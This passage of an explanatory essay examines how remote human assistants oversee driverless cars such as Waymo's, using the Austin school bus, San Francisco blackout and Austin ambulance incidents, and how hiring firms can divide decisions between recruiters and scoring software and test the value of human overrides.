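The assistant may have had a poor view. The bus and the Waymo faced each other across several lanes, and the three cars that passed between them could have briefly hidden the stop arms. Flashing lights are easy to miss in a quick look at a video. But the weather and light were good, and Waymo's assistants can rewind the video.

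The wording of the question was risky in any case. It combined two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. It also left out whether the car should stay where it was. An assistant who misread "active signals" as turn indicators could have answered honestly without realising that the answer would send the car past a school bus.

Nobody outside the investigation knows how carefully the assistant looked. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time, and the second measure rewards quick answers. The assistant may also have seen other drivers passing the bus and assumed it was safe. Markey's office asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether the pictures were out of date. Neither is a likely explanation, because the assistant worked in Michigan, where Waymo's typical delay is 150 milliseconds, and the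 bus was not moving. Waymo logs every session, so investigators should be able to find out what was on the screen and for how long.

The best-documented part of the failure is that the software accepted the false answer. All seven companies told Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice, but this car did not. Motional gave the example of a path with an object in it. A check like that can detect a collision course, but it is much less useful against a false statement about flashing lights, which were what the software could not assess with confidence.

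The software could still have demanded more evidence. Suppose it estimates a 70 per cent chance that the signals are on, and assistants give the wrong answer to this question 1 per cent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is

0.7 × 0.01 / (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) = 2.3 per cent

Even at that low chance, the car should still wait if passing a loading school bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly. A second "No" from another assistant would reduce the chance to about 0.02 per cent, low enough for the car to drive on, provided that the two assistants' errors were independent. They would not be if both had the same bad view.

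Koopman describes another case, in San Francisco, in which an assistant wrongly told a Waymo that a red light was green. The car entered the junction, which led to a mishap involving a crossing vehicle that had right of way, though nobody was seriously hurt. Neither case shows how often assistants are wrong, since correct answers rarely make the news.

### When the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a remote human assistant before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog. The cars sat idle while they waited, according to KQED's *Is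 Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. KQED and the city's transportation authority say instead that more than 1,500 cars stopped. That would have been about half of a fleet spread over six cities, so it is more plausible that the figure counts stoppages and that some cars probably stopped several times.

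People had to go out and move more than 60 of the cars. Stalled Waymos delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation, according to the transportation authority, SFCTA (2026). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's line for emergency services 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

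A service can be well staffed for an ordinary day and still fail like this. Suppose cars send 100 requests a minute and each takes an assistant 30 seconds. On average, 50 assistants are busy. If the requests are independent, more than 70 assistants will be needed well under 1 per cent of the time. Now suppose the service has 70 assistants and a blackout adds another 50 requests a minute. The assistants can answer only 140 of the 150, so the queue grows by 10 a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach an assistant.

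These figures are invented, and a real queue would probably grow faster because stalled cars get in one another's way. Soon after the blackout, Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have to free particular cars first. Smith also speculated that the cars had lost their connection or rejected the advice, or that Waymo had a poor system for ordering requests. Waymo's later account supports a simple overload, but the company also told the city that it had created a system for prioritising problems, which suggests that the order of the queue mattered too.

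Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The two are hard to separate, because the software's requests for confirmation created the demand for remote help. Waymo says it introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was new. Smith adds that a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not is arguably better described as Level 3 than Level 4.

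Waymo has since added staff for major incidents, though it would not tell the city how many. It can also now alert the whole fleet to a power cut, so that cars at dark junctions need not request help. The alert is the better remedy because all the cars lacked the same fact, and it makes little sense for 70 people to supply it repeatedly. However, a mistaken alert would also reach every car.

### The ambulance on Nueces Street

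A gunman killed three people and injured 15 others in Austin's nightlife district on 1 March 2026. The first emergency call came at 1:58 am. An ambulance commander told a city meeting that about eight minutes later a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, The Austin Chronicle reported.

The car had been picking up a passenger nearby and was attempting a U-turn. A bystander's video shows it sideways across the road while a woman pleads with it to go. About 30 seconds into the video, a police officer arrived and scanned a code on the car's side to contact Waymo. He got in about 30 seconds later. He then took nearly another minute to switch off the self-driving system with Waymo's help and drive the car into a garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*.

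The ambulance took another route, and local officials did not think the delay had significantly hindered the response (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Officials later said that as many as five Waymos had blocked emergency crews that night, according to local news coverage collected by the AI Incident Database.

Anyone standing in Nueces Street could tell that the car had to move, and in an ordinary taxi the driver would have heard them shouting. Koopman told Axios that people "have an amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation". The officer moved the car by driving it, which was possible because Waymo's cars still have steering wheels. A car without one, such as Tesla's Cybercab, would need to be moved remotely or towed.

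The firefighters in San Francisco had a similar problem. They can phone Waymo to ask for a car to be moved, but their deputy chief of operations told the city that they cannot always get through, and that remote staff sometimes cannot move the car. A California law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line that connects emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds. That would shorten the wait, but it would not help when remote staff cannot move the car.

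### What seven companies would not tell a senator

Markey wrote to the seven companies in February 2026. His office reports that Waymo is the only one with assistants overseas and the only one where a substantial share of assistants lack a US driving licence. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need a local licence instead. Waymo says it trains them in American road rules and leaves the most complex tasks, such as dealing with the police after a collision, to a team in the United States.

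None of the companies would say how often its assistants step in. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests is not material, since the software resolves most of them itself. It added that requests per mile have fallen. May Mobility objected that companies count requests differently, so comparisons could mislead. Motional said only that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent.

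Waymo's staffing figures don't show how many requests its remote assistants handle either. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants could handle 8,400 an hour, or about three and a half per trip. The actual number could be far lower, but Waymo hasn't published enough to calculate it.

May Mobility has a point about comparisons. Koopman, who is no defender of the industry, also warns that pressure to reduce requests makes cars less safe, because a car may carry on when it should have requested help. But companies could publish more useful figures than a raw count, such as how often an answer changed what the car did, how often it was wrong, and how long cars stood in traffic while they waited. At the hearing on the blackout, Waymo also declined to say how long its cars had blocked the streets.

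### Koopman's five conditions

Koopman lists five problems that companies have to solve before large numbers of driverless cars can operate safely with remote help. The table restates them as conditions and adds a relevant case for each.

| Condition | Relevant case |
|---|---|
| The software very reliably detects situations that it was not trained to handle | Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes |
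| It responds safely to those situations | A driverless taxi run by Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it |
| It requests help whenever that would reduce the risk, and the company can add staff quickly in a surge | Waymo's assistants fell behind in the San Francisco blackout |
| The person has enough time and sensory information to understand the scene | An assistant misjudged the school bus in Austin, though the reason is unknown |
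| The company is clear about how far safety depends on that person | An assistant told a Waymo that a red light was green |

Meeting one of these conditions makes another harder to meet. Software that is better at detecting when it is uncertain sends more requests, so the company needs more people on call for the day when every car requests help. A company can save money by setting the software to send fewer requests, but it then risks more cases like the closed lanes.

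Even an ideal assistant would respond too late to some dangers. In Santa Monica, a Waymo going 17 mph braked but still hit a child who had come out between two queuing cars. The child reported minor injuries. An assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Waymo says that remote assistance is not meant for avoiding collisions, and no arrangement that takes seconds to respond could serve that purpose.

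Waymo defends its programme by saying that its assistants give advice and the software does the driving. The company retests the assistants every six months and withdraws their certification at once if they make a mistake. In 2025 an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, confirmed that the programme followed the industry's guidelines and counted as assistance rather than remote driving. Waymo also points to its low rate of serious crashes.

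Much of this is persuasive. The crash record includes any harm from bad advice, so wrong answers cannot have caused serious crashes often enough to cancel the software's advantage. The short delays are also good evidence against the claim that distance alone makes advice dangerous. But the audit examined training and procedures and did not measure how often answers are right.

### How much of the street reaches the screen

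A remote assistant contributes general understanding more than local knowledge. The assistant can apply that understanding from a distance because it depends on what the cameras show and what most adults know about roads.

The rest is harder to provide remotely. Koopman points out that a remote person may be unable to tell where a sound is coming from, cannot feel the road, and may have a poor picture at night. The assistant also joins after the situation has begun, which rewinding the video only partly fixes, and leaves after a few seconds to help a car in another city. They have no chance to learn that a dip in the road floods or that a street fills with people when the bars close. Tesla tries to hire people who know the local driving laws, but laws are the easiest kind of local fact to write into software.

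Waymo's director of product management told San Francisco that the assistants' location "had no implications" for the blackout. He was probably right about the delays, since Waymo was short of free assistants, not of assistants who knew the city. The city's dispatchers and firefighters did know what was happening in the streets, but some of them were on hold.

San Francisco's emergency and fire departments have asked Waymo to connect its software to their "avoid the area" notices, so that a warning from the scene would reach the cars without passing through an assistant. Waymo's representative would not commit to this at the hearing in March. A direct channel would need strict limits on who could use it, because otherwise a stranger could easily misdirect or steal a car. With those limits, the bystanders in Nueces Street would still have had to wait for the officer.

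## How should the final say be divided, and how can one tell whether it helps?

A company can split the final say between people and software. It can let a person override any decision, or let the software decide when its confidence is high and pass the rest to a person. It can also have people supply facts or ratings that a fixed rule combines, or bar the software from situations it handles badly.

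| Arrangement | Conditions that favour it | In hiring | In driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person may override anything | The person often has facts the software lacks, and soon sees the results | A head chef sees the scores but hires anyone they like | A driver supervises a Level 2 car |
| The software passes on uncertain cases | The software's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and the case can wait | Recruiters read only the applications with middling scores | A stopped driverless car sends a question to a remote assistant |
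| People supply facts and a rule decides | People notice things well but weigh them inconsistently | Interviewers' ratings go into the score | City staff mark a flooded street on the cars' map |
| The company bars the software from some situations | A simple test identifies the situation in advance | Software may not reject anyone for changing jobs often | Driverless cars stay off freeways |

### When a person may override anything

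An unrestricted override lets a person correct a mistake that nobody foresaw and that the software gave no sign of making. It improves results only if these corrections do more good than the person does harm by overriding good decisions, and Hoffman, Kahn and Li's study of managers suggests that they may not.

An employer can reduce the risk by letting recruiters add applicants to the interview list freely but requiring a checkable reason for each removal. The company loses only an hour if a recruiter wrongly adds a low-scoring applicant, but if one wrongly removes a high-scoring applicant, it may lose a good employee and never find out.

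A needless override on the road usually does so little harm that drivers should have the same freedom to override the car, but this helps only if they are watching when the car makes a mistake.

### Passing on uncertain cases

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) set out a method for choosing which cases to pass on. It needs software whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of all the statements it rates 80 per cent likely to be true, 80 per cent are true. Let x be the software's probability and V(x) the share of cases that people get right when they see it. Software that picks the likelier answer is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The company should therefore pass a case to a person only if

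V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

The company doesn't need to know why people do well or badly, because V(x) already reflects their knowledge, their effort and any misplaced confidence.

The three economists estimated V(x) in July 2024 with 1,501 American participants, who each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. They also saw an estimate of the probability that each statement was true from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, which had no web access. When the estimate was 50 per cent, participants were right 62 per cent of the time. When it was below 33 or above 69 per cent, they would have done better to accept the model's answer.

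In September, 2,000 new participants tried several arrangements.

| Who decided | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People, without the model's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the model's probability | 72.3% |
| The model | 73.3% |
| The model when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The model when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases gave the best results and cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the model's probability for the uncertain cases made no detectable difference, because a probability near 50 per cent carries little information.

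People did worse than the model on cases where it was confident, mainly because they trusted their own impressions too much. Of the statements that participants in the first experiment called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. Agarwal's earlier study of radiologists found a different bias, in which they gave too little weight to the AI's information. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. Recruiters could have either bias, so an employer would have to measure V(x) for its own staff.

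As software improves, fewer cases need to be passed to people. In an August 2026 update, the economists recalculated the best division for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. The share of statements passed to people fell from 45.5 to 13.9 per cent, and the predicted gain over full automation fell from 2.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Letting people decide everything with the model's help would lower accuracy from 86.4 to 83.0 per cent. These predictions assume that people respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. The 0.4-point gain is also too small to rely on, because when the economists checked 20 of the new model's apparent mistakes, they found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

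An employer could use the same division by having recruiters read only applications with middling scores. Recruiters have time to look into these, for example by phoning a former supervisor the next day. A driver on a freeway can travel almost half a kilometre before watching the road normally again, so the car would have to request a takeover at least that far before the hazard. On the road, this division mostly suits cars that have already stopped or can stop safely while they wait.

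### When the software is confidently wrong

Agarwal and colleagues calibrated the model's probabilities before showing them to anyone. They acknowledge that this left people no chance to add value by correcting misplaced confidence. Companies can also calibrate their software on past cases, but new cases may differ from those.

Suppose software handles 1,000 applications. It is confident about 700, of which it gets 35 wrong, and sends the 300 it is unsure about to recruiters. Then several depots close, and the software wrongly rejects 60 more of the 700 for changing jobs too often. Its accuracy on confident cases drops from 95 to 86 per cent, but its stated confidence stays the same because the files don't include applicants' reasons for leaving jobs. Recruiters still see only the 300 uncertain applications, so the recruiter who knows about the closures can't correct those rejections.

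If a driverless car mistakes a closed freeway lane for an open one, nothing prompts it to request help. Lowering the threshold at which the software refers cases to a person would not reliably catch such errors, because the software may be highly confident when it makes them.

The employer can have recruiters check a random sample of the confident decisions. If they read 34 of the 700 files, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one belongs to a wrongly rejected depot worker. If they recognise the mistake, they can search for similar files and reverse those rejections. Carmakers can review recordings in the same way, but this can only help prevent later mistakes.

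### Advice for people who will ignore some of it

Software that gives recommendations can be more useful if its designers allow for the person's knowledge. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) describe a person's response to a recommendation in two parts. One is the active decision, which the person makes if the software recommends nothing. The other is compliance, meaning whether the person follows a recommendation when there is one. Thus

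final decision = the recommendation, if there is one and the person complies; otherwise the active decision

If nobody does the opposite of a recommendation out of spite, a recommendation affects the outcome only when it changes what the person deciding would have done. The designer should therefore look at the applicants whose outcome would change, rather than at how accurate the recommendations are across all applicants.

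McLaughlin and Spiess tested this with 1,083 online participants, who each made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants. Participants saw which role each applicant wanted, while the software used only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were suitable, compared with 60 per cent of sales applicants and 40 per cent of communications applicants. Someone who made the best use of either the role or the personality type alone would have been right 76 per cent of the time.

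One version of the software gave the most accurate recommendations possible from personality type alone. It recommended hiring everyone of type E, because three of the five were suitable. But two of those three were engineers, whom participants already knew to be suitable. Another version left out the engineers and gave the best advice for everyone else, so it recommended rejecting type E. Anyone who always followed that version would have been right only 72 per cent of the time.

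Participants got 69.5 per cent of decisions right without recommendations and 76.2 per cent with the version of the software that was more accurate by itself. They got 81.6 per cent right with the version that ignored engineers, because they often overrode it for engineers and followed it for others. This is complementarity, since neither participants nor software could get above 76 per cent alone. Participants got 78.8 and 80.1 per cent right with two other versions, which withheld recommendations for some personality types.

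These participants knew more exactly than real recruiters usually do what the software had left out. They could consult a chart showing how well each personality type suited each role, and the researchers had excluded people who failed questions about it. Even so, 376 of the 961 who received recommendations misunderstood something about their version of the software. The benefit was clearer among those who understood their version.

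For an employer without such a chart, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest studying the mistakes recruiters make unaided. For each kind of applicant, the software should recommend hiring if the applicants recruiters now reject would, on average, be worth hiring. It should recommend rejection if the ones they now hire would, on average, be better turned down. Otherwise it should recommend nothing. The rule is safe only if recruiters are at least as likely to follow a recommendation when their own decision would have been wrong as when it would have been right.

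The framework doesn't apply well to supervised driving, because the car acts first and the driver reacts. It fits remote assistance better, but with the roles reversed. The human assistant recommends an action, and the software either follows the recommendation or doesn't. In the Austin school bus case, the software followed bad advice.

### People supply the facts and a rule decides

People are often better at gathering information than at weighing it. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies of employees and students. Each study compared a formula with people who had the same information or more. For job performance, the correlation between prediction and result was more than 50 per cent higher for formulas than for people. Formulas did better even when the people were experts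 who knew the job and the organisation.

Part of the reason is that people weigh information inconsistently. A recruiter might give a test a lot of weight for one applicant and little for the next. Kuncel and colleagues describe earlier research in which analysts worked out the average weights behind an expert's past judgements and applied them to every case. This formula usually predicted better than the expert did.

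A recruiter's knowledge can still enter the formula. Suppose the warehouse company's rule for the applicant with four short jobs is

score = 67 − 9 × number of short jobs

which gives 31. If the recruiter confirms that all four depots closed and the rule leaves those jobs out, the score rises to 67. If the recruiter can confirm only three closures, it rises to 58. The company should later refit the weight, because short jobs that ended for other reasons may be a worse sign than short jobs in general.

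If the scoring system has no field for something the recruiter knows, the company can ask the recruiter how far that information should move the score. This works better than asking the recruiter for a complete forecast. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (2021), Ibrahim, Kim and Tong found that the advantage of asking for an adjustment was larger when people were less consistent in using the data the algorithm already had. The advantage was smaller when they were less consistent in judging their private information, and it disappeared for a perfectly consistent person.

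Suppose a recruiter's reading of the same CV varies by about 10 points from day to day, and their estimate of how much the closures matter varies by about 5. If these errors are independent, a complete score from the recruiter varies by √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points, while an adjustment for the closures alone varies by only about 5.

The company should also tell recruiters that the score counts short jobs but not the reasons for leaving. Otherwise recruiters may correct for something the score already includes. This advice is consistent with what Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong found in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*.

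A recruiter can abuse this arrangement by exaggerating an adjustment to get a favourite hired. Agarwal and colleagues left such designs out of their experiment partly because people might exaggerate. The company can limit how much a recruiter's impression changes the score and allow larger changes for facts that someone else has confirmed. Exceptions like Meehl's broken leg call for a larger change than any limit permits, so the company may still have to allow a few overrides.

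People can give a self-driving car facts before a trip or while it is stopped. A city official can report a burst water main to every car at once. But a driver at freeway speed doesn't have time to report a swerving lorry and wait for the car to recalculate.

### Keeping the software out

A company or regulator can bar software from a situation without waiting for it to become uncertain, as California did when it ordered Waymo to keep its driverless cars off freeways. The order is much broader than the fault, which concerned closed lanes, but a narrower rule would have been hard to apply. A ban on entering closed lanes would depend on the software recognising them, which it had failed to do, whereas freeways are marked on any map.

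The company can forbid its hiring software to reject applicants automatically for changing jobs, or it can send every applicant from a military career to a recruiter. It cannot exempt only the applicants who had good reasons for changing jobs, because their files don't include the reasons.

Banning software from handling a situation helps only if the alternative is better. Recruiters may be worse than the score at judging applicants with military careers, and those applicants may wait longer for an answer. On the road, the alternative may be an ordinary driver or a longer route on city streets. Whoever imposes a ban should decide in advance what evidence would end it, because the software will produce no new record of its performance in situations it no longer handles.

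### Reasons other than accuracy

An employer may want a person to have the final say even if this makes decisions no more accurate, so that someone has to answer for a rejection and an applicant can appeal to someone able to change it. A recruiter who approves every score without reading the file provides neither benefit. European Union law partly reflects these reasons. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 25 May 2018, generally prohibits basing decisions with significant effects solely on automated processing. When it allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can demand human intervention and contest the result. The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, treats recruitment software as high-risk. It requires the software to let people disregard or reverse its output, and employers to assign oversight to people with suitable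 training and authority. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027, so the start date may have changed.

### Why a log of overrides is not enough

An employer could log every override and see how the people hired turned out. But the log would be misleading because it would have no outcomes for applicants whom recruiters rejected against the software's advice, a problem called selective labels. The outcomes of hired applicants with the same score can't replace the missing ones. Suppose a recruiter hires people who score 31 only after learning that their depots closed, and nine in ten do well. Their success is weak evidence about how the rejected applicants who scored 31 would have done. McLaughlin and Spiess list this problem among the obstacles to designing recommendations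 from past decisions, because those decisions depended on information missing from the data.

Existing records allow a limited check. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* proposes testing whether experts can distinguish between cases that look identical to an algorithm. A company could have recruiters rate all applicants before hiring, then compare new employees who had the same score. If those with higher ratings do better, the recruiters probably know something that the score doesn't capture. But they may still use that knowledge badly when they override the score, and the check excludes everyone the company rejected.

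### Drawing lots over disputed vacancies

A better test uses vacancies for which the recruiter prefers someone other than the top-scoring applicant. The recruiter first records their choice and whether it rests on a checkable fact or an impression. The company then offers the job to the top-scoring applicant in a random 10 per cent of these cases and to the recruiter's choice in the rest. Somebody fills the vacancy either way, so the company can compare outcomes between the two groups without guessing how rejected applicants would have done.

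Suppose a large employer fills 10,500 vacancies a year and one in five is disputed. Of these 2,100 disputed vacancies, 210 go to the score's choice and 1,890 to the recruiter's. A hire counts as a success if, six months later, the person is still there and a supervisor who doesn't know who chose them rates their work satisfactory. The results below are invented.

| Recruiter's reason | Recruiter's choice succeeded | Score's choice succeeded | Difference |
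|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | 504 of 630 (80%) | 42 of 70 (60%) | 20 points |
| Impression | 819 of 1,260 (65%) | 84 of 140 (60%) | 5 points |
| All disputes | 1,323 of 1,890 (70%) | 126 of 210 (60%) | 10 points |

The standard error of the overall difference is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,890 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 210) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with a benefit of about 3 to 17 points. If the estimate of 10 is right, letting recruiters win every dispute would produce 210 more successful hires a year than following the score every time.

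For overrides based on checkable facts, the plausible gain is about 8 to 32 points, so the company should keep allowing them. For overrides based on impressions, the plausible range is from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of 14, so the company should keep drawing lots over them before it decides whether to allow them.

A comparison has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference if the standard error is no more than that difference divided by 2.8. This example therefore needs about 2,100 disputes to detect a difference of 10 points. An even split would need only about 710, but about 355 jobs would go to the score's choice instead of 210. With the 10 per cent draw, detecting a difference of 5 points would take nearly 8,000 disputes. A firm with 50 disputes a year would have to pool its results with those of other firms that use the same software.

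The company should exclude some disputes before the draw, such as one in which the recruiter has found a forged safety certificate. If an applicant declines the offer, the vacancy has to stay in its original group, whoever eventually fills it. Otherwise the comparison might favour whichever side chose applicants who were easier to recruit. The test also can't detect good applicants among those rejected by both the recruiter and the score, so the company would have to interview a few of those applicants at random. It should repeat the test after a major software update.

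If the employer does not want software to settle any dispute, it can randomise the recommendations instead. McLaughlin and Spiess describe a design in which a company randomly assigns cases to different recommendation rules, one of which may be to give no recommendation. Recruiters make every decision, and the company compares the results. This measures how well each rule works with the recruiters, but not whether they should have the final say.

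### Replaying takeovers

A company can simulate what would have happened if a driver had not taken over from the car. Engineers reconstruct the scene from the car's recordings, start the simulation just before the driver intervened, and let the same version of the software continue to see whether it crashes, breaks a traffic law or drives on safely. This helps the company judge the takeover without an experiment that randomly stops some drivers from braking for pedestrians, which no company should run. Hiring has no equivalent test, because a company cannot simulate the career a rejected applicant would have had.

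Suppose engineers replay 1,000 takeovers, and the software crashes in 30, breaks a law in 150 and copes in 820. Over the same period, the cars had 10 real crashes in which the software made a mistake and the driver did not intervene in time. The software therefore made 40 mistakes that would cause a crash unless the driver intervened in time. Drivers caught 30 of them, or 75 per cent, a figure that crash records alone cannot provide.

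The company also has to count the harm that takeovers cause. If a driver swerved and hit another car, and the replay shows that the software would have stayed safely in its lane, that crash counts against the driver. If two of the takeovers ended this way, the drivers prevented a net 28 crashes.

A simulation is less certain than a fair draw because nobody knows whether a pedestrian would have jumped back or the car behind would have braked. Engineers should therefore run each replay many times with different reactions. They should also check the scene against the raw camera recordings. If they build it only from what the software detected, any obstacle the software missed will be missing from the simulation too, and a car that would have hit it will seem to drive safely. Because a carmaker has an interest in the result, outside experts should choose and examine some of the replays.

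Remote assistance allows a simpler check. The company can give a random sample of past questions from its cars, with the same recordings, to other assistants who don't know the original answers. Where the answers differ, an expert can take as long as necessary to find the right one, and engineers can simulate what the car would have done after each answer. The expert should also examine some cases where everyone agreed, since all the assistants may have made the same mistake.
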